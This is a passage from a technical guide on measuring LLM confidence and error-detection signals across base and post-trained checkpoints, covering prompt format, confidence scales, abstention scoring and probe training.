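The template doesn't consistently raise or lower accuracy. In *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026), adding it to an otherwise unchanged prompt with one solved example lowered accuracy on 200 mathematics questions for all six models tested. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) found a small gain on MMLU for all six assistants they tested, 1.1 points on average, but they also slightly changed the wording of the instruction.

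### First-token scores and written answers

Multiple-choice tests can be scored without having the model write out an answer. The researcher ends the prompt with "Answer:" and compares the probabilities of A, B, C and D as the next token. *Look at the Text* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) explains that this method suited early base models, which followed instructions too poorly to give interpretable free text. Assistants can answer in text, and their first token is often not one of the option letters.

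In *My Answer is C* (2024), Wang, Ma and colleagues asked six assistants to reply to MMLU questions with a single letter, then measured how often the most probable letter at the first token differed from the written choice. The two differed on 51.4% of questions for Llama2-7b-Chat and 13.2% for the 70-billion-parameter version. The 7b model's accuracy was 34.9% by first token and 41.0% by text. *Look at the Text* adds Gemma-7b, which usually began its replies by repeating "Answer:". Its mismatch rate was 56.8%, and its accuracy was 30.2% by first token and 50.8% by text.

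Those models are old, but post-training still concentrates probability on a habitual opening. In *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026), the assistant version of Gemma4-31B gave its most likely first token a probability of 0.995 on school mathematics problems, while the base model spread probability much more widely. Forcing the assistant to start with a less likely token barely changed how often it was correct. The first token's probability therefore reflected the assistant's style and gave almost no information about whether its answer was correct.

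Scoring scripts can still mark correct answers wrong because of how the replies are formatted. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, tested five small assistants on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, with a scorer that read only the first character of each reply. Average accuracy was 79.6% with ordinary prompts but 14.2% with a prompt that asked for reasoning first, because the replies opened with words like "The" and "Let". Searching the same replies for a final answer raised accuracy to 75.5%. Adding "Final answer:" to each reply and letting the model supply one letter gave 80.8%.

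A confidence score can fail in the same way without any visible sign. P(True) is the probability of the word "True" when the prompt asks whether a given answer is correct. *Scoring the Wrong Question* (Guo, Zhang et al., 2026) examined the version in lm-polygraph, a software library for uncertainty scores. Its prompt labels the two choices (A) and (B), so on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, three Qwen3 assistants would usually have replied with a label, but the library measured the probability of "True". The average AUROC was 0.473. When the researchers instead started the reply with "The possible answer is (" and compared the probabilities of A and B, the average was 0.868 for the same answers.

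Guo and colleagues recommend adding up the probabilities of the permitted answers at the position where the script reads them. If the median sum is below 0.5, then on at least half of the questions most of the probability is on other tokens. On another of their prompts, which asked for a forecast, the median sum was 0.39 for one small assistant and about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ for Qwen3-4B, so the position a script reads can be nearly usable at one checkpoint and useless at the next. A low sum is a warning, but the score can still be good. On TriviaQA, dividing P(True) by the combined probability of "True" and "False" gave an AUROC of 0.860, although the two words together had less than a ten-millionth of the probability.

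The usual fix is a prefill, where the first words of the model's reply are written for it so that the answer has to come next. Ansari gave base models two solved examples followed by "A:", and started the assistants' replies with "Answer: ". Without the prefill, the comparison would have mixed the effect of post-training with the effect of fixing the answer's position. The space after the colon also needs to be handled consistently, because *Mind the Gap* found that treating it as part of the answer token instead of the prompt could raise accuracy by up to 11%, and moved Qwen 2.5 72B ahead of Llama 3.1 70B Instruct.

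For open-ended questions, such as the Hungerford one, it's simpler to let every checkpoint write its answer, then grade the text. That way, you need prefills and first-token checks only for the confidence.

### Three arms separate training from format

To measure the effects of post-training and the template separately, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested each of six models in three ways: the base model without a template, the post-trained model without one, and the post-trained model with one. They used MMLU and took the probabilities of the four answer letters as confidence.

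| Arm | Accuracy, Llama 3.1 8B | ECE, Llama 3.1 8B | ECE, average of six models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, no template | 62.8% | 0.066 | 0.062 |
| Post-trained, no template | 68.8% | 0.118 | 0.193 |
| Post-trained, template | 69.1% | 0.167 | 0.220 |

The first two arms differ only in weights, so the difference between them is the effect of training. The last two differ only in format. On average, post-training raised ECE by 13.1 percentage points and the template added 2.7. A researcher who compared only the base model with the finished assistant would attribute the whole 15.8-point rise to training.

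Individual models differ widely from the average. For Llama 3.1 8B, training added 5.1 points and the template added 4.9, almost half of the total. For Qwen3 4B, training added 19.7 points and the template 0.2. For Llama 3.1 70B, the template added slightly more than training, 2.9 points against 2.2. You therefore can't use the average to correct a particular model's result.

The template step also changes the wording, since the plain prompt began "The following is a multiple-choice question (with answer)" and the chat prompt told the model to answer the question. The design has no base model with a template, so it measures the training effect only in plain text. That effect might be different inside a chat, if a base model could handle one.

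The researchers repeated the three arms, this time asking the models to state their confidence. They scored every percentage from 0 to 100 as a possible reply, corrected for the advantage of short labels, and took the most probable one. This produces a number even for a base model that wouldn't write one. Cacioli (2026), in *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, dropped a planned hypothesis because the base version of Llama 3 8B stated no confidence when it continued a question-and-answer text. A number from forced scoring may rest on tokens that the model almost never produces, so the check on total probability applies here too.

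For Llama 3.1 8B, the chat template improved the ECE of the stated percentage from 0.649 to 0.513 but worsened that of the letter probabilities. Since format can move two signals in opposite directions, each signal needs to be tested in all three arms, and the measures should include AUROC. Suppose a probe leads verbal confidence by 0.10 in the base arm, by 0.09 after post-training without the template, and by 0.02 after post-training with it. The lead shrinks by 0.08 in total, but 0.07 of that comes with the template.

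### The same answer as the model's own or the user's

A chat template also assigns every sentence to a speaker. When a researcher asks an assistant how confident it is in the answer "England", that answer usually appears in the assistant's turn, but it could also appear in the user's message as a proposal to assess. In a base model's plain text, the answer has no assigned speaker.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared the two positions on MMLU. They put each of the four options in the assistant's turn or in the user's and asked for confidence in three ways: P(True), a percentage, and one of seven phrases from "Very low" to "Very high". Their results for six open models, and for GPT-5.2 as a check, include the extra confidence that an answer gets in the assistant's turn:

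| Method | Extra confidence, six models | Extra confidence, GPT-5.2 | ECE, base model | ECE, assistant's turn | ECE, user's turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.158 | 0.076 | 0.096 | 0.288 | 0.190 |
| Percentage | 0.181 | 0.112 | 0.393 | 0.608 | 0.429 |
| Phrase | 0.268 | 0.222 | 0.340 | 0.501 | 0.240 |

(The ECE columns are averages over the six open models. They are high partly because three of every four options are wrong, and the models gave many of those high confidence as well.)

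When models state confidence as a percentage, moving the answer to the user's turn shrinks the gap between assistant and base model from 21 points to 4. When they use phrases instead, the assistants are 16 points worse than the base models with the answer in one position and 10 points better with it in the other. The effect also appeared on questions without answer options, where the extra confidence was 0.075, 0.165 and 0.196 for the three methods.

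"Own" answers here are answers in the assistant's turn, including many that the model wouldn't have chosen. The two prompts also differ in a word or two, because one asks about "your answer" and the other about "the answer". The researchers' suggested cause, a belief in one's own work, may therefore be wrong. For comparing checkpoints, it's enough to know that the answer's position matters.

The increase was uneven, which can change AUROC, whereas a uniform increase would not. One cluster of wrong answers had confidence near 0 in the user's turn and up to 60% in the assistant's, so it's worth computing AUROC for both positions. The user's turn, with the wording "the answer", is closer to what a base model sees. The assistant's turn is better for measuring how a deployed assistant rates its own replies.

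### Rating scales and favourite numbers

Models state some confidence values far more often than others. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six recent assistants to state their confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100, and found that the three most common values made up 78.2 to 92.1% of each model's reports. GPT-5.2 most often gave 95. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 100 on 68.4% of questions, and 79% of its answers to those questions were correct.

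Post-training changes which numbers a model tends to write, even when the numbers have nothing to do with confidence. When Ansari asked for random numbers, base models gave multiples of ten roughly the probability they would have under an even spread, while assistants gave them at most 12% of that probability. The preference is reversed in confidence reports, where about nine in ten numbers are multiples of five. A shift in stated confidence between checkpoints may therefore partly reflect a change in these number preferences.

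Dai and Wang then varied the scale. They measured how much information the reports carried with a ratio from psychology, which is 0 if confidence is unrelated to correctness and 1 if it carries all the information the model has for the task:

| Model | 0–5 | 0–20 | 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.63 | 0.79 | 0.71 |

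The 0–20 scale was best for all seven models in this part of the study, but its advantage varied by model. Gemini led Llama by 0.03 on the usual scale and tied with it on 0–20, so changing the scale can create or remove a difference between checkpoints. Unusual ranges did worse. On a 60–100 scale, most confidence reports stayed near the top, and the ratio for GPT-5.2 fell to 0.69.

A 0–20 scale is a sensible default for assistants. It may not be best for base models, which the study didn't include, so a second scale is a useful check. If a base model needs solved examples that include a confidence, those examples should show several different values. In *My Answer is C*, a sample question with the answer C made Llama2-70b-Chat's first token favour C about 85% of the time on opinion surveys.

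The confidence scale can even disrupt the answers. Cacioli asked seven small assistants 524 trivia questions, once with a percentage scale and once with ten verbal confidence classes. Five of the models answered 59 to 76% of the questions correctly with percentages, but only 0.2 to 4.2% with classes. A likely reason is that the second prompt asked for the class of "the answer above" without ever asking for an answer. The percentages bunched near the maximum, a familiar problem that creates ties. Asking for confidence in a separate step can help protect the answers.

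### Replies without a readable confidence

Some replies contain no confidence that a script can extract. Dai and Wang saw decimals or ranges such as "85–90" in about 8% of pilot replies until they asked for a whole number. On a scale from 3 to 38, up to 21% of replies fell outside the scale. The wording of the task also affects how many replies are readable. Karmakar and Chatterjee could read a confidence from fewer than 5% of Mistral-7B-Instruct's replies on three of five datasets with one phrasing, but from 29 to 100% with three others. An average over phrasings would have looked moderate and hidden the failure.

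Researchers often drop unreadable replies, which is harmless only if those replies are a random sample. They were not random in Cacioli's data, where 18.8% of correct answers lacked a readable confidence, compared with 10.1% of wrong ones. Other researchers assign unreadable replies a confidence of 0. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) does this and notes that it can shift the results of a method with up to 5.9% unreadable replies.

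To see how much the rule matters, take Cacioli's two failure rates and suppose that the readable replies have an AUROC of 0.65 and confidences above 0. A random correct answer and a random wrong one both have a readable confidence in 0.812 × 0.899 = 73.0% of pairs. If every unreadable reply counts as 0, the correct answer wins outright in another 0.812 × 0.101 = 8.2% of pairs, where only the wrong one is unreadable. Both are unreadable, and tie, in 1.9%. The AUROC is then

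0.730 × 0.65 + 0.082 + ½ × 0.019 = 0.57.

Dropping the replies with missing confidences gives an AUROC of 0.65, and scoring the missing confidences as 0 gives 0.57, for the same model and replies. The AUROC would be 0.74 if the missing confidences were as favourable as possible and 0.47 if they were as unfavourable as possible. A base model with few missing confidences and an assistant with many could differ by that much with no change in the signal.

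The first step is to reduce the failures by searching the text with a better pattern, or by asking again and allowing only valid numbers. The results for each checkpoint should report the share of failures that remain, separately for correct and wrong answers. AUROC should then be computed for all three signals on only the questions where every signal has a score at every checkpoint. Otherwise the probe, which always gives a number, would be evaluated on a different set of questions from verbal confidence. Replies that give no answer need a separate rule from answers that lack a confidence.

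### One shared format, the best format for each, or a grid

There are three reasonable ways to choose formats, and they answer different questions.

| Choice | Question it answers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One plain format for all | How did training change the response to the same input? | Assistants work outside their usual format |
| Best format for each checkpoint | Which signal works best when people use each checkpoint as intended? | Training and format change together |
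| Grid of checkpoints and formats | How much of the difference comes from each? | Cost, and some combinations fail |

*LLM DNA* (2025) tries to detect which models are related from their answers, and its accuracy rose by 1 to 3% when the chat models answered without their templates. That supports using plain text to compare weights, but it's weak evidence about how assistants behave for users. *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable* (2026) used a plain prompt for its main comparison of Qwen2.5 base models and assistants, then repeated it with the template. The assistants scored higher at every size in both formats, but the template made the measured margin much larger for two of them. Repeating a comparison this way can support a claim about which model scores higher, even if the size of the difference remains uncertain.

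The best prompt format for each checkpoint should be chosen from the same number of candidates, using questions that are not in the final test. In Karmakar and Chatterjee's tests, the gap between the best and worst of four prompts on a sentiment task was 50 points of accuracy for Mistral-7B and 8 for Phi-4-mini. Someone who tries ten prompts on the assistant and one on the base model may therefore mistake the benefit of a longer prompt search for a difference between the checkpoints.

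A full grid is rarely possible, since a base model may produce nonsense in a chat template, so the three arms cover only the combinations that work. *As a Language Model* (2026), which studies how models refer to themselves, likewise switches the template on and off to separate the effect of the weights from that of the format. Comparing error signals across the three arms takes modest compute. The probe and consistency need one run in each arm. With two rating scales, verbal confidence needs eight runs, two in each plain arm and four in the template arm, where the answer can be placed in either turn. Each of these eight runs asks a short question about answers that the checkpoints have already given.

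## Handle refusals and abstentions

An assistant asked which country Hungerford is in may reply "I don't know" or decline on policy grounds, while a base model prompted with solved examples will usually name a country. The assistant's reply has no correctness label, and a signal that rates finished answers can't score it. If researchers leave such replies out, they test the two checkpoints on different questions.

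### Which questions go unanswered

Models tend to decline the questions they would get wrong. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) had four models answer 1,000 four-option factual questions, then asked the same questions with a fifth option for not answering. The models' confidence in the first round predicted which questions they declined in the second. Confidence had about ten times the effect of the alternatives tested, such as the question's wording.

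Forced answers also suggest that models tend to decline questions they would get wrong. In *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026), Qwen3-8B was right on 53.8% of the questions it chose to answer after a search, but on only 10.9% of those it declined and then had to answer. But models also decline some questions they might get right. In *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025), models trained with penalties for wrong answers declined problems that models with lower penalties often solved.

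Post-training can raise or lower the number of abstentions. In *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026), SFT and ORPO (a relative of DPO) raised refusals to between 84 and 95% in three models that read images. After DPO, the same three models refused 31%, 40% and 89% of the time. In *When Silence Is Golden* (2026), SFT made models answer more questions, including unanswerable ones, even when the training was supposed to teach abstention. Training for reasoning may also reduce abstention. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (Ravikumar, 2026) cites an average 24% loss of abstention ability, which *AbstentionBench* (2025) measured on two pairs of models.

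### Four ways to score an abstention

Return to the 1,000 answers with high, middle and low scores. Suppose a later checkpoint gives the same answers with the same scores, except that it abstains on the 200 questions with a low score. If it had to guess, it would still get 40 of those right. Researchers can drop the abstentions, count them as wrong, give them the lowest confidence, or force a best guess:

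| Treatment | Correct | Wrong | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop | 655 | 145 | 81.9% | 0.776 |
| Count as wrong | 655 | 345 | 65.5% | 0.906 |
| Lowest confidence, counted as wrong | 655 | 345 | 65.5% | 0.906 |
| Lowest confidence, labeled by a forced guess | 695 | 305 | 69.5% | 0.857 |
| Force a guess | 695 | 305 | 69.5% | 0.857 |

Dropping the declined questions means assuming that they are a random sample. After dropping, there are 655 × 145 = 94,975 pairs of a correct and a wrong answer. The correct answer has the higher score in 475 × 120 = 57,000 pairs, and another 33,475 are ties, which count half, so AUROC is (57,000 + 16,737.5) / 94,975 = 0.776. AUROC falls because dropping removes the 160 wrong answers that the signal caught most easily. Someone comparing the two checkpoints would wrongly conclude that training had raised accuracy by 12 points and damaged the signal.

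Dropping abstentions can also change how the signals rank. Kumaran and colleagues found that verbal confidence helped predict abstention in all four models, even when confidence from token probabilities was also used as a predictor. Dropping abstentions may therefore remove many of the answers that verbal confidence would have ranked lowest. A probe whose scores are less closely related to abstention is affected less.

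Counting abstentions as wrong assumes that the model would have got none of them right. It also changes the event that the signals predict from "gives a wrong answer" to "fails to give a correct answer". That can be a sensible target for someone deciding whether to send a question to the model. But a probe trained on those labels can score well by recognising questions the assistant will refuse, which it can't do with a base model that never refuses.

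The lowest-confidence rule gives abstentions a score but no label, so researchers have to combine it with another rule. It doesn't change the results for the signal in the table, which already gave abstentions its lowest score. But if a signal gives all 1,000 answers the same score, moving the 200 abstentions to the bottom raises its AUROC from 0.50 to 0.73 with labels from forced guesses, and to 0.79 if abstentions count as wrong. The rule adds information from the model's decision to abstain to every signal, which can hide differences between signals.

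Forcing the model to guess keeps all the questions and the original meaning of an error. This works only if the model complies and asking for a guess doesn't change the answer or the scores.

### How the cost of an error changes the order of models

How abstentions are treated also affects accuracy rankings. Ravikumar re-scored published results of 2024 models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. A correct answer earned 1 point, an abstention earned 0, and a wrong answer lost 1 or 2 points.

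In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026) provide similar figures for current models. They gave eight models 194 questions drawn from Arctic research, with four possible answers and an option to abstain. The table applies the same scoring to results derived from their published rates for questions whose correct answer was among the options. All figures are percentages or points per 100 questions.

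| Test | Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Score if errors cost 1 | Score if errors cost 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | o1-preview | 42.7 | 48.1 | 9.2 | −5.4 | −53.5 |
| SimpleQA | GPT-4o | 38.2 | 60.8 | 1.0 | −22.6 | −83.4 |
| SimpleQA | Claude 3 Sonnet | 5.7 | 19.3 | 75.0 | −13.6 | −32.9 |
| Arctic | ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 57.5 | 42.3 | 0.2 | 15.2 | −27.1 |
| Arctic | Claude Fable 5.1 | 44.7 | 19.2 | 36.1 | 25.5 | 6.3 |
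| Arctic | ChatGPT Astra | 34.1 | 2.9 | 63.0 | 31.2 | 28.3 |

GPT-4o ranked second of eight models by accuracy, but sixth with a one-point penalty for each error. Claude 3 Sonnet rose from seventh to first with a two-point penalty. Among the 2026 models, a one-point penalty moves Sol from first to sixth and Astra from seventh to first.

Other benchmarks give partial credit for abstentions. *KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang et al., 2026) awards one point out of three. Under this scoring, GPT-5 mini and GPT-4.1 mini got similar scores (49.6% and 48.1%), although GPT-5 mini declined 49.7% of the questions and GPT-4.1 mini declined 0.4%.

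Abstention on this scale also leaves too few errors to evaluate an error-detection signal. Each model gave 582 responses to the Arctic questions that had a correct option. Sol got about 246 of them wrong and Astra about 17. An AUROC for Astra's answers would be extremely noisy, and it would not cover the 63% of responses in which Astra abstained.

### Abstentions caused by the prompt

A model may also abstain because of how the prompt is worded. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested 12 checkpoints from the SFT, preference and final stages of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The prompts stated a scoring rule under which the model should abstain if its chance of being right was below some threshold. At a threshold of 75%, adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. With that line included,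 raising the threshold from 50% to 90% barely changed abstention, which fell by 0.8 percentage points.

The line had a large effect even without a scoring rule, but its size varied by model:

| Final checkpoint | Abstention without the line | With the line |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 12% | 58% |
| Tulu 3 8B | 2% | 23% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 1% | 81% |
| SmolLM3 3B | 5% | 48% |

OLMo 3 abstains more than OLMo 2 without the line and less with it, so testing a single prompt can't establish which is more cautious. User pressure also affects models unevenly. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026), a user who insisted on a claim raised abstention by 41 points in gpt-oss and barely changed it in Gemma when the evidence was neutral.

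Answer options can also make a model abstain on questions it is able to answer. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of adding "Unknown" to the options of true-or-false logic problems. Three models chose it 34.5% of the time on average, and accuracy fell by 19.8 points. On ordinary four-option questions, the same addition produced at most 7.4% abstention. Replacing "Unknown" with a random word such as "Cerulean" changed the selection rates on the logic problems by no more than 6.2 points.

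When Ling and colleagues then removed the option to decline, the models solved 66% of the problems they had declined, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. If the models can solve a share k of these problems without guessing and guess on the rest, then k + (1 − k)/2 = 0.66, so k is about 32%. Across models and datasets, k ranged from 5% to 67%.

Not all of these "unknown" answers are abstentions in the usual sense. In logic, "unknown" can also mean that the premises don't settle the matter, and the models gave that reason for at least 94.6% of their "unknown" answers. Some of these answers may be reasoning mistakes. Dropping them would still remove many solvable problems, probably more from an assistant than from a base model. Small Gemma 4 models chose "Unknown" more often after instruction tuning, although the difference largely disappeared at 26 and 31 billion parameters. It's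 therefore safer to leave any option or invitation to abstain out of the main comparison.

### A forced guess after each abstention

Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, obtain an answer to every question in two stages. The first prompt asks for an answer with a confidence, or "I don't know". It announces 1 point for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for abstaining, and adds five principles about truthfulness and evidence. After each abstention, the researchers ask for a best guess and its confidence. They can then measure whether the model declined the right questions:

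- Coverage is the share of questions the model answers in the first stage.
- Error capture is the share of all eventual wrong answers that the model had first declined to give.
- Retention is the share of all eventual correct answers that the model gave in the first stage.

They combine the last two as J = error capture + retention − 1, which is 0 if abstention is unrelated to correctness and 1 if the model declines exactly the questions it would get wrong. In the running example, coverage is 80%, error capture is 160/305 = 52%, retention is 655/695 = 94%, and J is 0.47. The decision to abstain is a two-valued signal with an AUROC of (1 + J)/2 = 0.73, the same AUROC the useless signal had above when it incorporated that decision.

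The researchers tested the method on PopQA, a set of factual questions that includes many about obscure subjects. The last column here follows from the others:

| Model | Coverage | Wrong among first-stage answers | Error capture | Retention | J | Correct among forced guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 56% | 36% | 64% | 81% | 0.44 | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 71% | 32% | 50% | 88% | 0.38 | 22% |
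| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 45% | 52% | 69% | 81% | 0.49 | 9% |

The models mostly withheld wrong answers, but they also withheld up to a fifth of the answers they could get right. For comparison, Zong and colleagues ranked answers by verbal confidence and withheld as many of the lowest-ranked answers as the model had withheld itself. This gave a J of 0.48 for GPT-5 mini, slightly better than the model's own decisions, but only 0.33 for Gemini and 0.28 for Llama. A plain instruction to reply "I don't know" when uncertain cut coverage to 29% for GPT-5 mini and 0.2% for Llama, so dropping abstentions would leave almost nothing to analyse for Llama.

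The two-stage design may bias comparisons between signals. The model gives its confidence in a forced guess after answering "I don't know", which may lower the number it gives. This would give verbal confidence an advantage over a probe on the question, which the decision to abstain doesn't affect.

### Two objections to forcing

Moon avoids that drawback by asking every question from the start with a prompt that forbids abstention. All the signals then refer to the same forced answer. The 12 checkpoints got between 35% and 61% of these answers right.

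One objection to forcing a guess is that it may not be the answer the model would have given. Moon shows that this can matter. He counted how many questions each checkpoint declined under a prompt that allowed abstention, then used P(True) to decline the same number. Per 100 abstentions, the checkpoints declined on average 6.8 more correct answers than P(True) did. But some answers had changed between the two prompts, and one adjustment for this lowered the figure to 1.3 while another raised it to 14.8. For a yes-or-no forecast of whether the model knew the answer, the adjustments changed the difference from −5.9 to +7.9 or +2.1.

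Moon compared decisions under one prompt with signals under another. Comparing three signals on the forced answers is less affected by this mismatch, because all the scores and labels apply to the same text. The result may still not hold for the replies users see. One way to check is to repeat the comparison on questions where the forced answer matches the answer given under the normal prompt.

The other objection is that some checkpoints won't comply. Moon's "never abstain" prompt worked fairly well on 3,000 trivia questions: OLMo 3 7B abstained on 28 and Qwen2.5-7B on 38. But 432 of OLMo 3's replies hit the length limit, compared with 27 of Qwen's. Counting both problems, OLMo 3 gave no usable answer to 15% of the questions and Qwen gave none to 2%. Refusals on policy grounds may be harder to overcome, because asking a model to guess only addresses uncertainty. With base models, solved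 examples that always contain an answer will probably work better than an instruction.

It can also be hard to tell whether a model has complied. When abstention was allowed, Moon's main grader, a language model, classified 12.7% of replies as declaring an abstention in the first sentence and another 7.7% as abstaining without declaring it there. For one reasoning model, the grader counted 20% of replies as abstentions, while a search for set phrases in the first sentence counted 1%. Some replies both refuse and answer, including up to 33% of those in one set-up in *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*. The same written rule has to apply to every checkpoint, for example that any reply committing to one answer counts as an answer.

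Each reply sampled to measure consistency needs the same check. If eight of ten samples are "I don't know" and the other two name different countries, a script that groups replies by meaning would put 80% of the samples in one group and report high agreement, even though the model answered only twice. The samples should therefore use the forced prompt too.

### Questions that every checkpoint answers

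If forcing the checkpoints to answer fails, researchers can restrict the comparison to questions that all of them attempt. The checkpoint that abstains most largely determines which questions remain. Adding another checkpoint can only shrink the set, and the remaining questions are likely to be easier.

The restriction can also favour one checkpoint. Suppose the base model answers all 1,000 questions, the assistant declines its 200 low-score ones, and the signal has a true AUROC of 0.857 at both checkpoints. If every question has the same score and label at both, the AUROC on the shared 800 is 0.776 for each, so the comparison is fair. But suppose the base model's scores are unrelated to which questions the assistant declines, both among the base model's correct answers and among its wrong ones. The base model's AUROC then stays at 0.857 while the assistant's falls to 0.776, so the signal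 appears about 0.08 worse at the assistant even though it is equally good at both.

Real checkpoints probably lie between these two cases. The shared set is useful as a second analysis, reported with its size and each checkpoint's coverage. Ravikumar similarly notes that calibration is strictly comparable only at matched coverage.

### Best and worst cases for the answers still missing

Another option is to calculate how much the missing answers could change the result. In the running example, accuracy would be 65.5% if all 200 missing answers were wrong and 85.5% if all were right. A probe on the question has a score even when there is no answer, so only the labels are unknown. Its AUROC could range from 0.595 if all 200 were right to 0.906 if all were wrong. For verbal confidence, the scores are missing too, and the range is even wider.

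These bounds need no assumption about why answers are missing, but with 20% missing they are usually too wide to rank the signals. Outside evidence can narrow them. If between 9 and 22% of the missing answers were right, as in the three models of Zong and colleagues, AUROC would be between 0.85 and 0.88. This narrower range depends on the assumption that this checkpoint's guesses would be about as accurate as those models' guesses.

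Bounds work much better for the few unusable replies that remain after forcing. In *Following the Preference, Missing the Optimum* (2026), a study of housing recommendations, 3.1% of model calls returned no usable output, and the failures were uneven across conditions. One rate of 39.0% would have been between 37.8% and 41.0% whatever the missing outputs contained.

The reasons answers are missing can also help. *Using Missing Types to Improve Partial Identification* (2016) analyzes an HIV survey in Malawi in which some test results were missing because of careless data collection and others because people refused. Treating only the first group as missing at random narrowed the bounds. For a language model, failed connections can reasonably be treated the same way, but "I don't know" replies can't, and neither can replies cut off by a length limit, since harder questions may lead to longer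 replies.

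## Train the probes under equal conditions

A probe learns from graded answers, so its AUROC depends on the model and on how many errors those answers contain, which layer the probe reads and how carefully it was tuned. If these training conditions differ between checkpoints, the probe's AUROC can rise or fall relative to that of verbal confidence and consistency, even when the hidden states are equally informative.

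### Refit the probe or carry it over

Researchers can train a new probe at every checkpoint, using that checkpoint's own hidden states and graded answers. This tests whether the hidden states contain information about errors in a form this kind of probe can find. Researchers can also train one probe and apply it unchanged to later checkpoints. This tests whether the same readout still works, which matters to anyone who monitors a model through a series of updates. An unchanged probe works directly only when the hidden states have the same length, so it can be reused on the assistant version of a 7B base model but usually not on a 32B model.

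Frozen and refitted probes can give different results, as the two-number states from the start show. The average state was (3, 1) before a correct answer and (1, 1) before a wrong one, so the probe used only the first number. Suppose that after post-training the averages are (1, 3) and (1, 1), with the same spread around them. The frozen probe now gives correct and wrong answers the same scores on average, and its AUROC drops to about 0.5. A refitted probe uses the second number and does as well as the old one did. But if a later checkpoint makes very few errors, a refitted probe may do worse than the frozen one, because it has few errors to learn from and the frozen one was trained on many.

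In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained linear probes for four properties, such as whether a request is harmful, on two assistants with 2 and 7 billion parameters. After light fine-tuning, the frozen probes lost a median of 0.037 to 0.057 AUROC, depending on the method, and 43 to 54% of them lost at least 0.05. Quantization, which stores the weights with fewer bits, lowered AUROC by a median of at most 0.006. When Duan refitted 42 of the probes, they recovered a median of 98% of the loss, so most of the information was still in the activations. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) also reports clear losses after fine-tuning on refusals and no comparable drop after quantization.

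None of those probes predicted the model's own errors. Liu, Lun and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances*, trained probes that did, on pre-training checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B and six benchmarks. One type of probe was a small network that read the hidden states of every layer. The other worked through small adjustments to the language model's own weights. These are their average AUROCs:

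| Probe | Trained and tested at step 200,000 | Trained at 200,000, tested at 1,400,000 | Trained and tested at 1,400,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads all layers | 0.764 | 0.741 | 0.771 |
| Adjusts weights | 0.674 | 0.583 | 0.674 |

The second probe scores equally well at both checkpoints when refitted, but its score drops by 0.09 when it is carried over without refitting. Someone who saw only the frozen probe's result might conclude that the model had become harder to probe.

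Sometimes a frozen probe and a refitted one both become less accurate. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* followed a model through RL with rewards for code. The frozen probe's accuracy fell from 0.864 to 0.714 and the refitted probe's fell from 0.864 to 0.792, so refitting recovered about half of the loss. The rest of the loss could mean that the model no longer has the information, or that this kind of probe can no longer find it.

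A probe refitted at each checkpoint is the better choice for comparison with verbal confidence and consistency, because researchers also measure those two afresh at each checkpoint. A frozen probe, trained only at the earlier checkpoint, should have its own row in the results. It needs the same prompt format at both checkpoints, because otherwise a drop in performance may come from the chat template. Its test questions must also be different from its training questions.

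### Two scaling laws

How many labels a probe needs depends on the model. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, trained probes on 20 base models with between 32 and a million labels each. They measured the probe error E, which is 1 − AUROC. With a million labels, it followed a power law in model size:

E(N) = A N^(−α),

where N is the number of parameters in billions, A is the error at 1 billion parameters and α sets how fast the error falls. With fewer labels, the error lies somewhere between this floor and 0.5, the error of a useless probe:

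E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) × B / (B + D√N).

D is the number of labels, and B is the number at which a 1-billion-parameter model is halfway from 0.5 to its floor. Because of the √N, a model four times as large needs half as many labels to reach its halfway point.

For the Qwen2.5 family, A = 0.15, α = 0.22 and B = 3,400. Take the smallest model, with N = 0.5, and 1,000 labels. Its floor is 0.15 × 0.5^(−0.22) = 0.175. D√N is 707, so the last factor is 3,400 / 4,107 = 0.83, and the error is 0.175 + 0.325 × 0.83 = 0.44. The predicted AUROC is therefore 0.56. The same sum for other sizes and budgets gives:

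| Model size | 1,000 labels | 10,000 labels | 1,000,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| 7B | 0.68 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| 72B | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Gap between 0.5B and 72B | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.12 |

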